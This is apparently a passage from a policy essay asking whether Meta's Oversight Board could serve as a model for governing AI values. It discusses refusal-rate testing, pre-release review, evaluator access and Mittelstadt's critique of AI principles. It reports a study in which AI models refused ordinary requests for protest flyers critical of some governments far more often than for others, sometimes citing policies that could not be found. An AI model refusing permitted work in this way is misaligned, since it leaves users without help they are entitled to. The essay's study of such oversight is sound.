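Rachel Adams, who runs the Global Center on AI Governance, questions whether the Board has the capacity and regional reach to identify harms across whole systems (Bhattacharya, in *Meta's Oversight Board races to govern the AI surge*). PC Gamer's *Meta-funded regulator for AI disinformation on Meta's platform comes under fire* reports another accusation, put directly to a co-chair, that the Board was "a bit of PR spin".

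*Is Meta's Oversight Board a Model for AI Governance?* (Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino, 2026) discusses whether the Board has protected Meta from regulation. Before he joined the Board, Yoshino worried about becoming a "heat shield" for the company, but he says he has seen no evidence that the Board has shielded Meta from regulation. He asks critics to compare the Board with having no such body at all. That comparison is fair as long as the Board has not discouraged legislation, and it remains uncertain whether it has done so in the United States.

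The companies' lack of interest is a more practical problem. Yoshino approached people he knew at other technology companies, and they turned him down. He concluded that they saw the Board as Meta's project and did not want to give a competitor the credit. They could also read its published decisions for free. Other platforms told Klonick that their reputations were not bad enough for them to need a board. Yoshino fears that AI companies will likewise wait for a crisis.

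His experience shows a conflict in the proposal, because publishing reasons gives a body legitimacy but also lets companies benefit from its work without joining or paying. Yoshino now thinks several companies should fund such a board from the start, and the founding member who wrote for Just Security suggests an industry-wide fund. A compulsory levy, like the fees that broadcasters pay Ofcom, would prevent free riding but require a law.

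### A ruling on one answer does not change the model

When the Oversight Board orders Meta to restore a post, everyone can see it again. If a board ordered Anthropic to supply a flyer that its AI had refused to write, the AI could still refuse the next person who asked for one. A body that only settles individual disputes is therefore not a good model for overseeing AI. A board could still oversee AI by making recommendations, which Yoshino considers the Oversight Board's greatest source of influence at Meta.

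An AI board could instead treat a pattern of answers as a case. The study gave every model up to 200 requests for critical material about each group of governments. Claude Sonnet 4 refused about 118 requests in the restrictive group and 32 in the permissive one. A board could tell Anthropic to bring the two refusal rates within five percentage points of each other or justify a larger gap, and the board could then repeat the test.

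A press council usually learns of a bad article when someone complains. AI reviewers need not wait for complaints, because anyone can ask a model the same question about two governments and compare the answers. Reviewers would also have to test popular products built on the model, since the companies that make them can add their own instructions.

### Changing the rule may not change the behaviour

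Meta can change a content rule and tell its moderators to apply the new version. An AI developer that rewrites its constitution still has to train the model, and the training may not work as intended. In the flyer case there may be no rule to rewrite, because the Board could not find the policies that some models cited.

A body that only approves codes would therefore miss the problem. An AI board could instead judge developers by what their models do, as Ofcom judged GB News by what it broadcast rather than what it had planned. The board should allow some error, because no developer can guarantee every answer. It should also check that a correction has not made the model worse at something else.

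### Models can disappear before a case ends

A ruling that applied only to one version of a model could easily arrive after most customers had moved to another. The version of Claude Opus 4 in the study dated from August 2025, eleven months before the Board published its results. Ofcom's case against GB News took about three times as long.

The value choice behind a model can outlast it, however, just as a newspaper's habits outlast any one article. A ruling should therefore bind the developer's later models, and reviewers should repeat the test at each release. Repeated tests can also detect improvement. The Future of Free Speech, a research group, assessed six AI systems in February 2024 and found that vague rules often led to undue restrictions. By its April 2025 update, some models had become more open. Reviewers should also test between releases, because the *LLM Civic Discourse Convening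 Topic Primer* cites evidence that companies change how their models handle political topics without announcing it.

The rapid replacement of models is a bigger problem for review before release. Developers recover a significant part of a leading model's cost in the few months after release, so each week of delay is expensive, as Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* argues. One proposed American framework would require a government evaluation before release but would not let the evaluator block the model. If the evaluator missed a deadline, the developer could go ahead with the release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that such a requirement would be only as strong as the agency's capacity to keep up.

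Research ethics boards can stop a study before it begins, but this power is not worth copying for most choices about an AI's values. A long delay is hard to justify over whether a model will unfairly refuse to write some protest flyers, because the developer can correct that after release. No correction could help Jesse Gelsinger, who died in a gene therapy trial. A long delay may be worthwhile if a model could help someone make a biological weapon. For other releases, developers could still run a short test for unequal treatment beforehand and publish the results.

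### What the overseers would have to see

The Board measured refusals using the access any paying customer can get, but explaining them would require more access. Reviewers could test a model before and after the later stages of training, in which developers shape how it answers. If the gap in refusals between governments existed before those stages, the original training data would be the likely source. If it appeared afterwards, reviewers would need to examine the examples and grading instructions used in those stages. Records of contacts with governments could show whether an official had asked for the change.

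Evaluators need access to the model, but they also have to keep their test questions from the developer, which could otherwise train the model to pass. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a trial involving Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in which, according to Google DeepMind staff, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The trial showed that prompts could be kept secret, but the partners published only their method and no score, so the public learned nothing about the model.

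An AI oversight board would have to be designed to have access to confidential records, but the comparison with existing bodies still holds. Research regulators have long inspected such records, and a contract or statute could give an AI board the same right. Without it, the board could show that a model treats governments unequally but might never learn whether anyone intended this.

### Mittelstadt's argument that AI is not like medicine

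By 2019, at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles or similar statements for AI, and the principles had come to resemble those of medical ethics. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt objected more generally that AI development lacks four supports that medicine has for its principles.

Doctors broadly share their patients' aim of better health and have a duty to put patients' interests first, whereas AI developers work for companies whose interests may conflict with those of users. Medicine's long professional history has also shaped its standards of conduct, and it has tested methods, such as ethics committees, for turning principles into decisions. Doctors who fail badly can be sued or lose their licences. Mittelstadt warned that without such supports, agreement on words like "fairness" can hide deep political disagreement.

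Mittelstadt was right that principles alone achieve little, but the history of research ethics suggests that shared aims and professional duties matter less than he thought. The doctors in the Tuskegee study belonged to an old profession with strong norms, and they still withheld penicillin. Ethics review became routine after Congress and federal agencies made it a condition of research funding. It also covers psychologists, who need not share any medical aim with their volunteers. Ofcom regulates broadcasters, which owe viewers nothing like a doctor's duty to a patient. Mittelstadt's argument is therefore much stronger against leaving AI ethics to developers' consciences than against outside enforcement. He himself proposed licensing the developers of high-risk AI.

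Some gaps have narrowed since 2019. Anthropic and OpenAI have replaced short lists of principles with long documents that address conflicts between values, and Stanford's review has tested one way of applying ethics to AI research. The flyer study adds a method for checking a model's conduct. The EU can now fine developers, and Carozza and Nossel report that most legal experts expect American courts to deny chatbots the immunity that protects social media companies from lawsuits over users' posts.

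Developers still have no general duty to put users' interests first. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its mission against profit, but that obligation is weaker than a doctor's duty to patients. No professional body can strike an AI engineer off a register. Lawsuits will also do little to constrain value choices like the one in the Board's study. Someone who asked a chatbot for a flyer and didn't get one has almost no grounds to sue, unlike someone it has defamed, who may be able to prove damage.
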